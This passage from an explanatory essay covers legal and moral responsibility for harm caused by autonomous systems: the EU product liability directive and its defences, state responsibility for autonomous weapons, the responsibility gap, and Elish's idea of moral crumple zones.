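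If the delivery robot injured the crouching child, a court could find the robot defective without deciding whether the cause was a wrong rule or a gap in the list, because the public can expect a pavement robot to keep clear of children. The company would count as the manufacturer even if it had built the robots only for its own use. The contractor whose wet concrete the robot ruined would have to rely on other law, because only natural persons can claim, and they cannot claim for property used exclusively for professional purposes.

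The claimant still has to prove the defect, the damage and the link between them, but the directive makes this easier. A claimant with a plausible case can ask the court to order the manufacturer to disclose relevant evidence. The court presumes a defect if the manufacturer fails to disclose the evidence, if the product breaks a mandatory safety rule meant to prevent that kind of harm, or if the product obviously malfunctioned in ordinary use. Where technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult, the claimant need only show that a defect, or its link to the damage, is likely. The recitals give machine learning as an example of such complexity, and a claimant does not have to explain how an AI system works to use this rule. The manufacturer can rebut any of these presumptions.

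It also has a defence for manufacturers who can prove that nobody could have discovered the defect, given the objective state of scientific and technical knowledge. The Council's text sets the standard at the most advanced knowledge accessible, whatever the company itself knew, so the defect must have been unforeseeable and not just unforeseen. The robot company could not use the defence for wet concrete, because the building trade has always known about it. The defence would fit a previously unknown form of icing much better.

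The defence that a danger was undiscoverable depends on the knowledge available both at launch and while the product is under the manufacturer's control. A manufacturer that can send software updates keeps control. Once one robot has revealed a danger, the company therefore probably cannot call it undiscoverable when another robot causes harm a year later, though courts have yet to settle how this will work. A separate defence, that the defect arose only after launch, is not available if the cause was software under the manufacturer's control or the lack of an update needed for safety.

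Member states can limit or exclude the defence for undiscoverable risks. Finland will continue to exclude it altogether, according to Reed Smith, while Hungary limits it for medicines and Germany excludes it for genetically engineered products. Finland and Sweden also propose to drop the requirement that a claimant's difficulties be "excessive", although it is unclear whether the directive allows this.

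Many states will probably miss the 9 December deadline for passing their own laws. Reed Smith counted three that had finished by late summer (Hungary, Croatia and Lithuania) and twelve with drafts. Germany has since finished too. Its act, published on 27 October, also lets courts order disclosure from third parties such as suppliers, according to A&O Shearman's *New Product Liability Act Promulgated* (2026). Eversheds Sutherland's *Same Rules; Different Routes* (2026) lists only Hungary and Croatia as finished in early November, but Reed Smith gives the Lithuanian act's date and number. France and Spain had reported no significant progress. Ireland had not published a draft by 4 December, according to Matheson's *The New EU Product Liability Directive* (2026), although the responsible department still expected to meet the deadline.

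A directive binds states and does not normally let one private party sue another. If a country is late in putting the directive into national law, an injured person may therefore have to rely on the old law, which courts must interpret in line with the directive as far as they can.

The EU has no separate liability law for AI. The European Commission proposed one but formally withdrew it on 6 October 2025, according to Touati, Stoliarchuk and colleagues (2026), in *Responsabilité des systèmes d'intelligence artificielle défectueux*. In Britain, the Law Commission, which advises on legal reform, proposed in October 2026 to treat software and AI systems as products. Its final report is expected in late 2027, according to Legal 500's *Your Software Is About To Become A "Product"* (2026).

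### Weapons and the responsibility of states

In war, different rules govern the responsibility of individuals and states. Scherer describes an imaginary autonomous weapon that mistakes a house for a sniper's nest and kills ten civilians. The weapon had learned in an earlier conflict that snipers often used houses with similar features. Soldiers in the area knew that glare from a nearby glass building made this house a poor position for a sniper, but the weapon's program did not account for glare.

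A commander is criminally responsible for a subordinate's war crime only if the commander knew or should have known about it and failed to act. Scherer argues that an officer could rarely have known enough to predict this attack. Predicting it would require training on how the model learns and familiarity with what the particular unit had learned in previous battles. Scherer concludes that the rules on command responsibility need to change.

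A state's responsibility does not depend on finding a guilty officer. Under the International Law Commission's 2001 articles on state responsibility, a state is responsible for the conduct of its armed forces even when they exceed their orders. It would be strange if a state could avoid responsibility for a weapon its forces chose to use just because the weapon did something they had not expected.

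The state might plead *force majeure*, which excuses a breach caused by an irresistible force or an unforeseen event. The force or event must be beyond the state's control and make it materially impossible to comply. A standard example is a storm that drives a military aircraft into another country's airspace. The plea fails if the state's own conduct caused the situation, or if the state had accepted the risk of it.

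Although an attack on an unlisted kind of civilian vehicle may well be unforeseen, the state could have complied with its obligations by not using the weapon there, and its decision to use it helped bring the situation about. US policy on autonomous weapons lists unanticipated situations as a cause of failure, so the United States could hardly deny that it knew of the risk. The plea is more likely to succeed if the weapon was reliable and an outside event interfered with it, such as a lightning strike that sent a missile off course. The commission's commentary also allows some scope for the plea when a state contributed to the situation unwittingly and in good faith.

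The unforeseen situation matters more at an earlier stage, when lawyers ask whether the state broke a rule. The laws of war require attackers to take feasible precautions to verify their targets, and many lawyers accept that an honest and reasonable mistake does not break that rule. The state would then have to show that it tested the weapon reasonably and made a reasonable choice of when and where to use it. This is similar to the question of reasonable effort in negligence.

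### The responsibility gap

Some philosophers have argued that there may be nobody to blame for what a learning machine does. Andreas Matthias, who introduced the term *responsibility gap* in 2004, argued that people are responsible for what a machine does only if they know enough about its behaviour and can control it. The makers and operators of a learning machine may be unable to predict or control what it does, and the machine itself is not the kind of thing one can blame. Robert Sparrow made a similar argument about autonomous weapons in 2007, giving reasons against blaming the programmer, the commanding officer or the machine.

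The most general excuse for a design error is that nobody foresaw the situation, and the first reply is that somebody chose to put the machine there. When a new situation leads to an injury, a company can honestly say that it did not foresee that situation, but it knew that a large fleet of robots would keep meeting new ones, even if it could not list them all.

Knowingly creating a risk is not enough to make a company blameworthy for the harm that results. Every driver knowingly creates a risk, and we do not blame drivers for every accident. If the company searched for missing situations, provided a sensible fallback and kept the robots slow, it may have taken a reasonable risk that turned out badly. It should still compensate the victim, explain the accident and repair the fault. So there may sometimes be no one to blame, but a law such as the EU directive can still require compensation.

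Sparrow would probably not be satisfied with this, because he holds that somebody must be open to blame for deaths in war. That is a stronger requirement than compensation, and much of the dispute depends on whether one accepts it. Those who accept it have a reason to keep autonomous weapons out of places where users cannot predict what the weapons will do.

### Blame for the nearest operator

The second reply is that in practice people usually do hold someone responsible. In *Moral Crumple Zones* (2019), the anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish argued that blame tends to fall on the nearest human operator, even one who had little control. She called this a *moral crumple zone* because the operator takes the blame and protects the reputation of the technology and its makers, much as a car's crumple zone takes the force of a crash and protects the driver.

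One of Elish's examples is the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear power station. A relief valve stuck open and let cooling water escape, but a light on the control panel led the operators to believe the valve had closed. The light showed only that the control system had sent the signal to close it. The designers had in effect assumed that the signal would close the valve, yet much of the early blame went to the operators.

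The remote worker who wrongly told a Waymo car that a school bus had no active signals could easily be blamed, as the last person involved before the car drove past. A fair account has to include both the worker's mistake and the design that relied on the worker's answer. The company had far more opportunity than the worker to prevent the outcome.

Elish's argument does not excuse every operator. Arizona prosecutors charged the operator in the Tempe crash and declined to charge Uber, but the operator had been streaming a video instead of watching the road. Responsibility depends on how much control the person had, that is, whether they had the information, time and means to act. A driver with a clear view and several seconds to brake had a good deal of control, much more than a missile crew with one minute, a false label on the screen and training to trust it.

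Design errors are especially likely to cause this kind of misplaced blame. A system that does not recognise a situation often hands control to a person, who must deal with something the designers did not prepare for. The company's records may then show that the machine followed its specification and the person made the last mistake.
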